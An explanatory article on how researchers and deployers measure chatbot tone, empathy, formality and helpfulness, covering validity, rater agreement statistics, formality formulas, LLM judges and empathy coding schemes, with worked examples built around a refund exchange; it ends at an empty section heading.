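# Measuring Tone, Empathy, Formality and Helpfulness in Deployed Chatbots

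## What is measured when a chatbot is called warm, formal or helpful

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The organisation that offers a chatbot to users, its deployer, steers it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. Two chatbots that run on the same model can therefore sound quite different, and either can change its manner overnight if someone edits its prompt.

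People describe a chatbot's manner in everyday words such as friendly, stiff, caring or useless. Measuring these qualities takes methods from psychology, linguistics and survey research. Tone is the attitude a reply conveys through its wording, and warmth is the part of tone that conveys friendliness and care. Formality is where a text falls between casual and official language. Helpfulness is whether a reply gets the user closer to what they wanted, and perceived clarity is how easy users say it was to understand. Deployers also care about task adherence, which means keeping to the assigned job when the user wanders off it. A behavioural trait is a tendency that recurs across an assistant's replies, so judging whether an assistant is warm takes a sample of replies rather than a single one.

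Deployers measure these traits to check a service, because writing "be empathetic" or "be brief" into a system prompt does not guarantee the result. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) used a system prompt to set five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5. With empathy at its lowest setting, the model still tended to answer a sad user with moderate to high empathy. The team added an instruction to draft a reply, compare it with the scale and revise it.

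Laboratories that train models compare the tone of successive versions, since new training can change it. Academic researchers mostly want to know how a trait affects people. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three exercise-coaching chatbots over six weeks, identical except in how much empathy they expressed. Participants struggled to tell them apart and often rated the unempathetic one more engaging and useful, yet the more empathic versions were associated with a larger average increase in step counts. The sample is too small to settle much, but a team choosing by ratings alone would have picked a different chatbot than if it had used only step counts.

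### One exchange, three measurements

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a birthday present came late and asks for a refund. Reply A is "Your refund request has been received and will be processed within five working days." Reply B is "Oh no, I'm sorry it missed the birthday! I've sent your refund through, so look for it by Friday."

Most readers would call B the more empathic reply. The question "which reply is more empathic?" can be about the words, an observer's judgement or the customer's experience, and each needs different data.

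Expressed empathy consists of acts that a reader can point to in the text. Reply B apologizes and mentions the missed birthday, while Reply A does neither. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' five-level scale, Reply A belongs at the bottom, where a reply shows no recognition of emotion, and Reply B belongs near the middle, where a reply acknowledges the emotion and offers minimal support. The score depends on whether the reply contains such acts, though a person may have to judge this.

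An observer's judgement is broader. Someone outside the conversation reads the transcript and judges how empathic the reply seems. The observer may be a trained coder, a paid crowdworker or an LLM judge, which is a large language model instructed to rate or compare other models' replies. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions from four rating schemes. One is whether the response expresses or alludes to "warmth, compassion, concern" or similar feelings. Another is how far reading the response would make the other person feel understood, which requires the observer to guess someone else's reaction.

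Researchers measure perceived empathy by asking users how understood or cared for they felt. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants rated statements such as "The chatbot considered my mental state" after each conversation. A customer can report this feeling directly and also knows things that the transcript doesn't show, such as whether this was the third late parcel of the year. In *SENSE-7*, by Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), 109 information workers rated the empathy of language models in 695 of their own conversations, and their explanations were often based on expectations they had never typed. Some customers may find B gushing and prefer A. Perceived empathy can also change when the wording stays the same. In an experiment described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, AI-written replies received higher empathy ratings when they were labelled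 as written by a human.

Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, call the user's rating "second-person" and the observer's "third-person", and point out that only the person who had a conversation can give it a second-person rating. Any number of observers can rate the same transcript, so it is straightforward to check their ratings against each other. A user's rating can't be checked this way because no second user had the same conversation.

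### Why the model's feelings do not come into it

Psychologists often measure empathy in people by asking them about themselves, but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of empathy, because a system trained on human conversation can claim to be empathetic whether or not it is. When Concannon and Tomalin asked the chatbot BlenderBot3 whether it was empathetic, it replied that of course it was, and sympathetic as well. They distinguish inherent empathy, an individual's actual capacity, from the empathy that others perceive, and note that even in humans researchers can only estimate inherent empathy through perceived empathy.

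None of the measurements of the refund replies requires the chatbot to have inherent empathy. The apology in B is visible in the text, the observer's rating records what the observer thought, and the customer's answer records how the customer felt. Users also seem to distinguish perceived empathy from inherent empathy. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded chatbot empathy as a simulation, but they could still describe the empathy they perceived.

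*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets out a causal theory of measurement, in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system under study and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. If "empathy" means felt concern, and the model feels none, no empathy score for a chatbot could be valid. A score for expressed empathy can be valid, because an expression such as an apology exists in the reply and deleting it should lower the score. The theory is therefore a better argument for naming the construct narrowly than for giving up measurement.

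Loose wording reintroduces the problem. Concannon and Tomalin criticise a rating instruction that asked annotators whether the speaker "understands the feelings of others". An annotator who believes that machines understand nothing would have to give both A and B the lowest score, which would then reflect that belief.

### From a quality to a score

Empathy is a construct, a quality that one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. An operationalisation is the rule that turns a construct into something that can be counted or rated, for example "one point for an apology, one for naming the customer's problem". Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn that computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same, which hides any mismatch between them.

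The developers of Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce called it empathetic and measured this by the number of conversation turns per session and the number of active users. Concannon and Tomalin object that heavy use doesn't show empathy, since a person can also play a computer game all day and nobody would call the game empathetic. In a refund service, counting turns would reward bad service, because a customer who has to ask four times produces more turns than one who gets the money at once.

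Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend writing an explicit definition that people can debate before anyone builds an instrument. In the refund exchange, for example, the definition would need to settle whether sending the money promptly is part of empathy. Suh and colleagues would count it in some form, because an appropriate response is one of their seven dimensions of empathic behaviour. A team that scores helpfulness separately would want to exclude it. More raters or better software cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about what "empathy" should mean. Data can show whether the raters noticed the apology in B, which is a question about the instrument.

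Once scores exist, two questions arise about them. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the named construct. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference with height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error,

ĥ = h + ε,

and if the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings closes in on h. Heights that people report on dating sites behave differently. Men and women both overstate them, men by more, and averaging ten thousand such reports leaves the overstatement in place. Random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, put it in their critique of LLM judges. Raters who all mistake exclamation marks for care will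 agree beautifully about Reply B, and their agreement will say little about empathy.

### Kinds of validity

Validity is a matter of degree and applies to a particular use of a score. Wallach and colleagues insist on rechecking it whenever an instrument moves to a new setting, so a rubric (written criteria for each score) that worked on counselling transcripts still has to be checked on conversations about refunds. Research on chatbots repeatedly uses four kinds of evidence for validity.

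**Content validity** is the extent to which the operationalisation covers the relevant aspects of the construct and leaves out the irrelevant ones. If a rubric rewards only the word "sorry", B gets no credit for mentioning the birthday, and a stock apology would score just as well.

**Convergent validity** is the extent to which scores agree with those from another validated measure of the same or a very similar construct. If trained coders reliably rank replies like B above replies like A for empathy, a new LLM judge should too.

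**Discriminant validity** is the extent to which scores correlate only weakly with measures of different constructs. B is more empathic than A, but it is also more casual and promises a specific day, so a score that favours B might reflect its empathy, its informality or its promise.

**Predictive validity** is how well scores predict a separate outcome that should be related to the construct. For example, customers who receive replies like B might send fewer follow-up complaints.

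Discriminant validity is the most doubtful kind of validity for chatbot measures, because the traits tend to occur together. One check is to score replies written to separate them. "We apologise that the present arrived after the birthday; your refund will follow within five working days" is formal and fairly empathic. "Yep, got it, refund's coming Friday" is casual and cold. A supposed empathy score that ranks the second above the first probably measures informality. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a statistical version, which tests whether a measure predicts outcomes tied to its own construct better than outcomes tied to another.

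One of the rating schemes that Kumar and colleagues tested has separate questions for empathy, relevance and fluency. The experts' answers overlapped so much that the three ratings together held little more information than one. The variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other ratings predict a given one, exceeded 10 for all three, meaning that the other ratings accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each.

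Many measurement theorists, following Samuel Messick, regard all these as evidence for a single argument about what a score means. In practice, researchers often gather narrower evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined eight leading social science journals for papers that used language models as measuring instruments, and found that the checks mainly addressed one aspect of validity. Chehbouni and colleagues report that early work on LLM judges relied on convergent validity, and that the human ratings used as the standard were themselves often poorly defined.

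### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of replies on which two raters give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose two raters each label 100 replies, agree on 80 of them, and each use the label "empathic" 70 times. Their labels must then be distributed as follows.

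| | Rater 2: empathic | Rater 2: not empathic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: empathic | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater 1: not empathic | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If each rater had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would say "empathic" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would say "not empathic" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Agreement expected by chance is therefore p_e = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests reading kappa through disagreement, which many people find easier. Here the raters disagreed on 20% of replies, a little under half the 42% expected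 by chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the raters still agree on 80 out of 100 replies but each labels 90 of them "empathic", p_e rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A shop whose assistant apologises in nearly every message would have this problem. Reporting agreement on each label separately also helps. In the table, the raters agree on 86% of their "empathic" labels (60 out of an average of 70) but only 67% of their "not empathic" ones (20 out of 30), which matters if the deployer mainly wants to find cold replies.

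Other statistics suit other kinds of rating. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha also compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it handles any number of raters, missing ratings and several types of scale. For the table above, it is 0.53. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores and gives the share of their total variation that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters or random error.

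What counts as good agreement depends on the construct. When Kumar and colleagues had three experts rate empathic communication, weighted kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across 21 questions, with a median of 0.58. The experts agreed well on whether a reply contained practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings (0.29).

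## Measuring formality and tone from the wording of replies

Expert raters often disagree about a reply, but a program that counts words always gives the same result for the same reply. It is therefore perfectly reliable, though its validity remains an open question. Formality is the easiest trait to count because so much of it lies in vocabulary and grammar. The simplest measure counts a single marker, such as contractions. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) treats contractions as a sign of informal register in texts about health misinformation. An earlier analysis of the same texts had linked a stray "t", probably left over from words like "don't", with model output from 2026. In the refund exchange, Reply B contains two contractions and Reply A none, so the count correctly ranks Reply B as less formal. But it would miss the informality of "Yep, refund coming Friday", which has no contractions,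 and this is a good reason to use broader measures.

### A score from parts of speech

In 1999 Heylighen and Dewaele proposed a formula that needs only the part of speech of each word. It rests on what they called deep formality, which *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) describes as avoiding ambiguity by making a text depend less on its context. "I've sent it" makes sense only to someone who knows who is speaking and what "it" is, whereas a stranger could understand "the shop has sent the refund". A writer who spells things out needs more nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles. A writer who leans on the context uses more pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The score is

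F = (noun + adjective + preposition + article − pronoun − verb − adverb − interjection + 100) / 2

where each term is the percentage of all words that belong to that class. Adding 100 and halving keeps the result between 0 and 100.

The table applies the formula to Replies A and B and to two other replies from the previous section, which separate formality from warmth. The formal and fairly empathic one is "We apologise that the present arrived after the birthday; your refund will follow within five working days", and the casual, cold one is "Yep, got it, refund's coming Friday". Each contraction counts as two words, "your" as a pronoun and "working" as an adjective. Conjunctions and numerals count only towards the word total.

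| | Reply A | Reply B | Formal and warm | Casual and cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Adjectives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Articles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Pronouns | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Verbs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Adverbs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interjections | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All words | 14 | 21 | 17 | 7 |
| **F** | **42.9** | **35.7** | **58.8** | **28.6** |

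In Reply A, the four formal classes make up 5 of the 14 words (35.7%) and the four informal classes make up 7 (50%), so F = (35.7 − 50 + 100) / 2 = 42.9. In Reply B, the shares are 33.3% and 61.9%, so F = 35.7. The order looks right, and the warm reply in the third column has the highest score, so the formula is not simply measuring coldness.

The gap between A and B is much less reliable than the decimal places make it seem. In a text of n words, moving one word from a formal class to an informal one lowers F by 100/n points, which is 7.1 points for Reply A. If the part-of-speech software labels "working" as a verb, A drops to 35.7 and ties with B. In a text of 1,000 words, the same mistake would lower F by only 0.1 points. Most chatbot replies are closer in length to Reply A than to a 1,000-word essay, so the F-score is better suited to a large batch of replies than to a single reply.

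The formula also has a problem with the passive voice, which using more text does not fix. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lists passive constructions among the marks of formal English, but every passive adds a form of the verb "be", which lowers F. Rewriting Reply A in the active voice, as "We received your refund request and will process it within five working days", raises F from 42.9 to 46.2, though few readers would call the new version more formal. The formula measures how much a text depends on its context, while everyday judgements of formality also involve convention.

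### Profiles of many features

One number cannot describe a register, the variety of language usual in a given situation. Registers differ in their grammar. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) notes, for example, that pronouns and nouns are distributed differently in a casual conversation and an official report. In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber published a fuller list of 67 features that a program can count, including past-tense verbs, adjectives placed before nouns, and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("cancellation" from "cancel"). He found that the features vary together along six dimensions, one of which runs from involved language, typical of conversation, to informational language.

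In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used the 67 features to compare human and model writing within one register at a time. They took five collections of human text from before the release of ChatGPT: transcribed conversations, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news articles. For each text, they wrote a prompt from its background information, such as the speakers and topic of a conversation or the summary of an article. Seven open models then wrote versions from these prompts without seeing the originals.

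The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Each text is represented by 67 numbers, one for each feature. The method gives every pair of texts a similarity score, from 1 if their numbers are identical down towards 0 if they are very different. It then adds the average similarity among the human texts to the average similarity among the model's texts, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a human text and a model text. If the features have the same distribution in both collections, texts are on average as similar to the other collection as to their own, and the result is close to 0. Unlike a simpler comparison of average rates, this statistic can detect a model whose texts all sit near the human average while human texts spread widely around it.

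As a baseline, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of human texts and measured the distance between them. In each of the five registers, the upper end of the range for these human samples was about 0.0025, and all seven models were further than that from the human texts. Showing a model up to three human examples usually reduced the distance slightly but never brought it within the human range. Relative to that range, the models were much further off in conversation than in wikiHow instructions. Their conversations were less involved than real ones. In every register, the models used longer words than people did, and they nearly always used more nominalisations.

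Model size did not determine which model came closest. Models from the Qwen family did best on conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B did best on research papers and instructions, so a ranking from one register does not reliably predict the ranking in another. Rewording the prompts for the conversation task changed the distances but not the order of the models. In four of the five registers, most models also varied less from text to text than people do. All seven were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well short of today's strongest, so the exact distances may not apply to current assistants.

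The method is awkward to apply to a deployed chatbot because it needs human writing in the right register, such as replies by the shop's own staff, and it needs long texts. Nieth and colleagues put the minimum for stable features at about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and cut all their texts to roughly that length. Reply A has 14 words. A deployer could join many short replies and profile the assistant as a whole, but would not learn which replies were too stiff. A small distance from the reference texts would not prove that the replies were good either, because the reference texts may be stiff too.

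### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new text, even a single sentence. It learns which features matter from the examples, so nobody has to choose them in advance. The quality of the labels therefore limits the quality of the classifier.

Two English collections appear often in this work. For Pavlick and Tetreault's collection, people rated the formality of sentences from news, emails, blogs and question-and-answer sites on a scale from −3 to 3. For Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), annotators rewrote informal sentences from Yahoo Answers in a formal style.

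Yu and colleagues compared three automatic raters on sentences from the first collection with average ratings above 2.5 or below −2.5, which should be easy cases. The figures are the proportion of sentences each rater labelled correctly.

| Rater | Formal sentences | Informal sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for one language | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Multilingual classifier | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
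| GPT-4o with a written definition | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.980 |

The multilingual classifier labelled every sentence formal, so its overall score of 0.175 is just the share of formal sentences in the test, and its kappa would be 0. On a test set with 90% formal sentences, the same classifier would have scored 0.90 and seemed reliable. A deployer who uses a ready-made classifier to check that an assistant is formal enough could easily be misled in this way, because the assistant's replies may nearly all be formal. Testing the classifier on a few dozen plainly casual replies would expose the fault in minutes.

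The labels in GYAFC have a different weakness. Yu and colleagues ran an existing classifier on the roughly 100,000 sentences that GYAFC labels formal, and it agreed with 91.1% of the labels. But when they gave GPT-4o a strict definition of formality and a sample of 1,000 of those sentences, it classified only 98 as formal. The 91.1% agreement is weaker support for the labels than it looks, because the paper cites the same earlier work for this classifier as for the multilingual one that classified everything as formal.

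The gap comes largely from how the annotators worked. They had to make an informal sentence more formal, and fixing the spelling and removing the slang was often enough. "Formal" in GYAFC therefore means "more formal than the original", and the label covers sentences such as "Blue is my favorite color." Human raters gave the formal rewrites an average of 0.38 on the scale from −3 to 3, barely above the middle.

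Yu and colleagues propose three levels instead. Informal text has slang, emojis, interjections or errors. Casual text is grammatically correct but uses contractions and addresses the reader directly. Formal text has hedges such as "it appears that", nominalisations and passives. Reply A has passives, which are a formal feature. Reply B has contractions, which are casual, but its "Oh no" is an interjection, so a rater still has to decide whether the reply is casual or informal.

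The figure of 98 in 1,000 depends on this definition as much as on GYAFC. Someone who thinks a plain, correct sentence such as "We received your request" is formal enough for business would accept many more. However, three human annotators confirmed that the corpus often mixes casual sentences with formal ones. *SQUINKY!* draws on Heylighen and Dewaele's theory that a writer can always make a text more formal by adding more context. Formality is therefore a continuum, and any boundary between "formal" and "informal" is a convention.

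The choice of boundary affects models as well as measurements. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.06 on F1 after training on GYAFC to make informal sentences formal. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. After training on 4,500 sentences sorted into the three levels, the model scored 0.88. GPT-4o judged the rewrites by the three-level definition, which favours the model trained on it, but 0.06 still means that almost none of the GYAFC-trained model's rewrites counted as formal.

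### Ratings on an anchored scale

An LLM can also rate a text on a graded scale. Unlike a word count, the rating can take account of the situation, but the numbers need definitions. The usual solution is to anchor the scale by describing some of its points in words. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used anchored scales to rate emails from a game in which players act as a human-resources officer and write about difficult situations at work. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated each paragraph on two scales, and each email's score was the average of its paragraph ratings.

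| Score | Empathy | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold, with no compromise or concern | Highly informal or blunt |
| 4 | Neutral or mixed in tone | Neutral |
| 7 | Warm, accommodating and clearly empathetic | Polished and corporate or professional |

The anchors show that both scales measure more than their names suggest. The empathy scale gives higher scores for accommodation, so Reply B might gain points because the money is already on its way, whatever its wording. The formality scale puts "informal" and "blunt" at the same end, although a solicitor's letter can be both blunt and formal. One email in the study told an employee, in stiff official prose ("it has come to our attention"), that the company was rigid and made no exceptions. It scored 1 for empathy, as expected, but only 4 for formality, perhaps because its bluntness offset its formal vocabulary.

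Across more than 600 emails, those written by LLMs were mostly both formal and empathetic, while those written by people varied much more. Hardly any emails from either source were formal and cold, which leaves the discriminant validity of the two scales in doubt. The human check on the ratings covered only four emails, each scored by two people and the LLM, which is too few for a meaningful measure of agreement. The paper also reports two different sets of agreement figures for these emails. Krippendorff's alpha for formality is 0.429 in the text and 0.578 in the table.

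*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) reports a larger check that covered only formality. GPT-4o-mini rated completions of sentence openings such as "I think that..." from 0 (highly informal) to 1 (highly formal). People rated 30 completions in each of four languages: English, Hebrew, Russian and German. The correlation between the LLM's ratings and the human ones was 0.62, which means the LLM's ratings account for about 38% of the variation in the human ratings.

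It's hard to say whether 0.62 is good, because only one person rated each language. The LLM is as good as a person if two fluent speakers would also correlate at about 0.6, but much worse if they would reach 0.9. The study also used the LLM's ratings for five more languages, including Thai and Amharic, without checking them against human ratings. The result still helps interpret GPT-4o's score of 0.980, which was for telling very formal sentences from very informal ones. That is much easier than grading the sentences in between, where most chatbot replies fall.

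### Why tone needs several scores

Formality is a single scale, though its ends are hard to define, while tone covers several attitudes that can vary independently. These include warmth, politeness (respect shown through courteous wording) and enthusiasm (energy). "We would be grateful if you could confirm your address" is polite without being especially warm. "Sorry, that was our fault, and it spoiled a birthday" is warm but not enthusiastic. "Great news!! Your refund is on its way!!" is very enthusiastic, and a customer with a disappointed child may find it insensitive. A single score for "good tone" would have to weigh these qualities against each other by an unwritten rule.

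Nguyen and colleagues found that small and large LLM judges preferred different emails from the game, and that ratings of tact explained the difference while ratings of politeness did not. Both groups mostly liked polite emails, but the larger models preferred the more tactful ones. The team defined tact as handling a situation without saying too much or causing problems later. Tact can conflict with warmth. In a scenario about a dismissed employee who might be rehired, a very soft or highly empathetic tone scores lower on the tact rubric for playing down the person's mistakes.

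Developers sometimes use a sentiment score as a shortcut because sentiment classifiers are inexpensive and widely available. These classifiers estimate whether the emotion in a text is positive or negative. An empathic reply to bad news has to mention the bad news, so "I'm sorry it missed the birthday" may well score as more negative than Reply A, which contains no emotion. The insensitive "Great news!!" would score as the most positive. Sentiment also changes with formality. In a study of formal rewrites, Yu and colleagues found that the sentiment had softened in 14% of general sentences and 24.5% of those from social media and chat. If an assistant's average sentiment falls after an update, developers can't tell from the score alone whether the assistant has become colder or merely more formal.

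### Level and fit

All the measures so far give the level of a trait, but many deployers care more about fit, meaning whether that level suits the user. Reply B has an F-score of 35.7 whoever receives it. It suits a customer who writes "hey my parcel's late, can i get my money back", but it might annoy one who has sent three careful paragraphs with a reference number.

LikeBench, a test of how well chatbots adapt to individual users, has a separate scale for fit. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play 50 invented users, each with a detailed personality and a preferred style of conversation. After each reply, the simulated user scored the chatbot on seven qualities from 1 to 5. For formality matching, the main criteria are:

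| Score | Formality matching |
|---|---|
| 5 | The reply feels like a natural continuation of the user's own tone and register |
| 4 | The reply is mostly aligned with how the user talks |
| 3 | The reply is passable but a little off |
| 2 | The mismatch in tone causes discomfort |
| 1 | The mismatch is jarring, for example a stiff reply to a casual user |

The rubric illustrates each score with a reply to a user who has just watched the comedy *The 40-Year-Old Virgin* and ends the message with "lmao". The reply scored 5 is full of slang and jokes about the film. The reply scored 2 calls it a "significant comedy film" and names the director. The reply scored 1 is "Yes, that movie is really funny. Which scene did you like most?" Most people would surely find that friendlier and less stiff than the reply scored 2. According to the rubric, it scores low because it is detached and ignores the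 "lmao", but those faults have more to do with enthusiasm than with formality. Raters who follow the written criteria could easily disagree with raters who follow the examples.

Of the five models tested, GPT-5 scored highest on formality matching (4.04) and Qwen3 235B lowest (2.45). The average was 3.42, the second lowest of the seven qualities, just above humour. All five models have since been superseded. A more lasting concern is that the scores show how well a chatbot suits Claude's simulation of a casual or formal person. Rahman and colleagues read the conversations of five of the 50 invented users and judged that the scores matched their own impressions, but they give no agreement statistic.

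Fit also involves more than matching the user's formality. Some of LikeBench's users want formal language at work and casual language elsewhere, and others want a neutral style from everyone. Measuring fit as the difference in formality between the user's message and the reply would give wrong results for these users, and it would rely on messages that are often even shorter than the replies. Measuring fit requires knowing or asking what the user prefers.

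### Formality without instructions

A model's formality also depends on the kind of text it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models received only the question. Each model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and the team compared the language of that reasoning.

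In the neutral condition, the models wrote in a formal register, closer to the school essays than to the Reddit posts or video scripts, and hedged more than in any other condition. Clichés were most common in the neutral and news conditions and about half as common in the two informal ones. These texts consist of reasoning about forced choices, so ordinary chat replies may differ. The tendency toward formal language does agree with the emails in Nguyen and colleagues' game and with the insufficiently involved conversations that Nieth and colleagues collected.

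A test that sends bare questions to a model therefore measures the formality of its default register, which may differ greatly from what customers see once the deployer adds a system prompt. Such a test may also rank models incorrectly. In a further experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write on 100 topics in each of the five contexts, and scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. The ranking of the models changed between contexts for all 11 qualities. The differences between models were typically a fraction of a percentage point, so a change of context could easily reorder them. A deployer who wants the warmest or least formal model should compare the candidates using the real system prompt and a sample of real customer messages.

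## Measuring empathy by coding transcripts

Early in 2023, Concannon and Tomalin told two voice assistants "I'm feeling anxious". Amazon's Alexa said it was sorry the user was going through this and suggested taking a break. Microsoft's Cortana answered "Sorry, I'm not able to help with that". Each reply contains one "sorry", but only Alexa's responds to the user's anxiety. Counting words would miss this difference, so someone has to judge what the words do for the user.

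Researchers code transcripts to make judgements of empathy repeatable. They write questions about the chatbot's reply, set a scale for each, and give raters (known as coders) definitions and examples. The coders read the user's message and the reply, then score the reply on every question. Several coders score some of the same replies so that the researchers can check how well the coders agree before relying on the scores.

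### EPITOME: three kinds of empathic act

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a widely used scheme developed with help from clinical psychologists. It divides expressed empathy into three kinds of act. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the other person feels or is going through. Explorations ask about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned. Coders score each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2).

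The examples in the table are replies to a forum post that reads "I am about to have an anxiety attack". The last two columns apply the scheme to the refund exchange.

| Kind of act | Weak (1) | Strong (2) | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | 0 | 0 |
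| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 0 | 0 |

Reply A gets three zeros because it only gives information, and EPITOME doesn't count information or advice as empathy. In Reply B, "I'm sorry" names a feeling, which points to a 2, but a coder who takes it for a shop's routine apology could reasonably give it a 1. "It missed the birthday" repeats a fact the customer supplied and infers no feeling from it, so it scores 0 as an interpretation. "You must have been embarrassed to turn up with no present" would score 2 as an interpretation, and "Was your son upset?" would score 2 as an exploration, but few customers want either from a shop. The scheme was designed for mental health forums, so a low score is not necessarily a fault in a refund service.

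A writer can also earn a 2 for interpretation by describing a similar experience, as in "I also have anxiety attacks at times". A chatbot that wrote this sentence would still score a 2, even though the claim would be false.

Sharma and colleagues trained eight freelance coders with up to an hour of phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The coders then scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies on a three-point scale, highlighting the words that justified each score. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.69 between pairs of coders, but they hardly used some levels of the scale. Among 7,062 post-reply pairs from the support network TalkLife, they found 1,351 strong interpretations and only 178 weak ones, so the scale was nearly binary for interpretations.

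Some evidence suggests that the codes have predictive validity. The team trained a classifier on them and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. Replies it rated as more empathic tended to get more positive feedback from the people who had asked for support. The team did not ask those people how empathic the replies felt, because of the ethical risks of questioning people in distress.

### Schemes that ask about effects and faults

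The Perceived Empathy scheme has nine questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Six cover how far the reply would make the other person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. The other three cover emotional support, practical advice and the effort the writer seems to have made. Despite the scheme's name, an observer can only guess how the other person would perceive the reply.

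Lend an Ear uses six questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Three cover strengths, which are validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding by paraphrasing. The other three cover faults, which are giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing the person's emotions. The overall score is the sum of the strengths minus the sum of the faults, so it ranges from −12 to 12.

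A deployer who mainly wants to catch hurtful replies needs a scheme that subtracts points for faults, so that these replies can score below neutral. Suppose the shop's assistant had written "These things happen. Next time, order a week earlier." On EPITOME this would probably get three zeros, the same as Reply A. On Lend an Ear, Reply A gets the minimum of 1 for each of three strengths and three faults, so its total is 3 − 3 = 0. The new reply also gets 3 for its strengths, but it might get 5 for unsolicited advice, 4 for dismissing emotions and 1 for self-focus, for a total of 3 − 10 = −7.

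*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Lend an Ear, a platform where people practise comforting a chatbot that plays someone in trouble. The experiment had 968 participants, and an LLM judge scored their 2,904 conversations. Participants' ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how much empathy they expressed, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. Of the participants who got feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error, compared with 2.9% of those who got no feedback. The coach taught much the same principles that the judge scored, so participants might only have learned to satisfy the scoring scheme. This is less likely because, in a follow-up, independent raters who compared pairs of conversations also perceived the changed behaviour as more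 empathic.

Both EPITOME and Lend an Ear were built to assess human supporters. Concannon and Tomalin wanted a scale that observers could use to rate dialogue systems, because research teams measured empathy so differently that nobody could tell which of two systems came across as more empathic. They adapted the Therapist Empathy Scale, which observers use to rate therapy sessions, and removed gestures and other non-verbal cues that a text-based system cannot produce.

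The schemes also score advice differently. EPITOME gives it no credit, Lend an Ear subtracts points if nobody asked for it, and Perceived Empathy scores it separately. For a refund service, where most customers want a solution, the choice of scheme could determine which of two assistants scores higher on empathy.

### What experts can and cannot agree on

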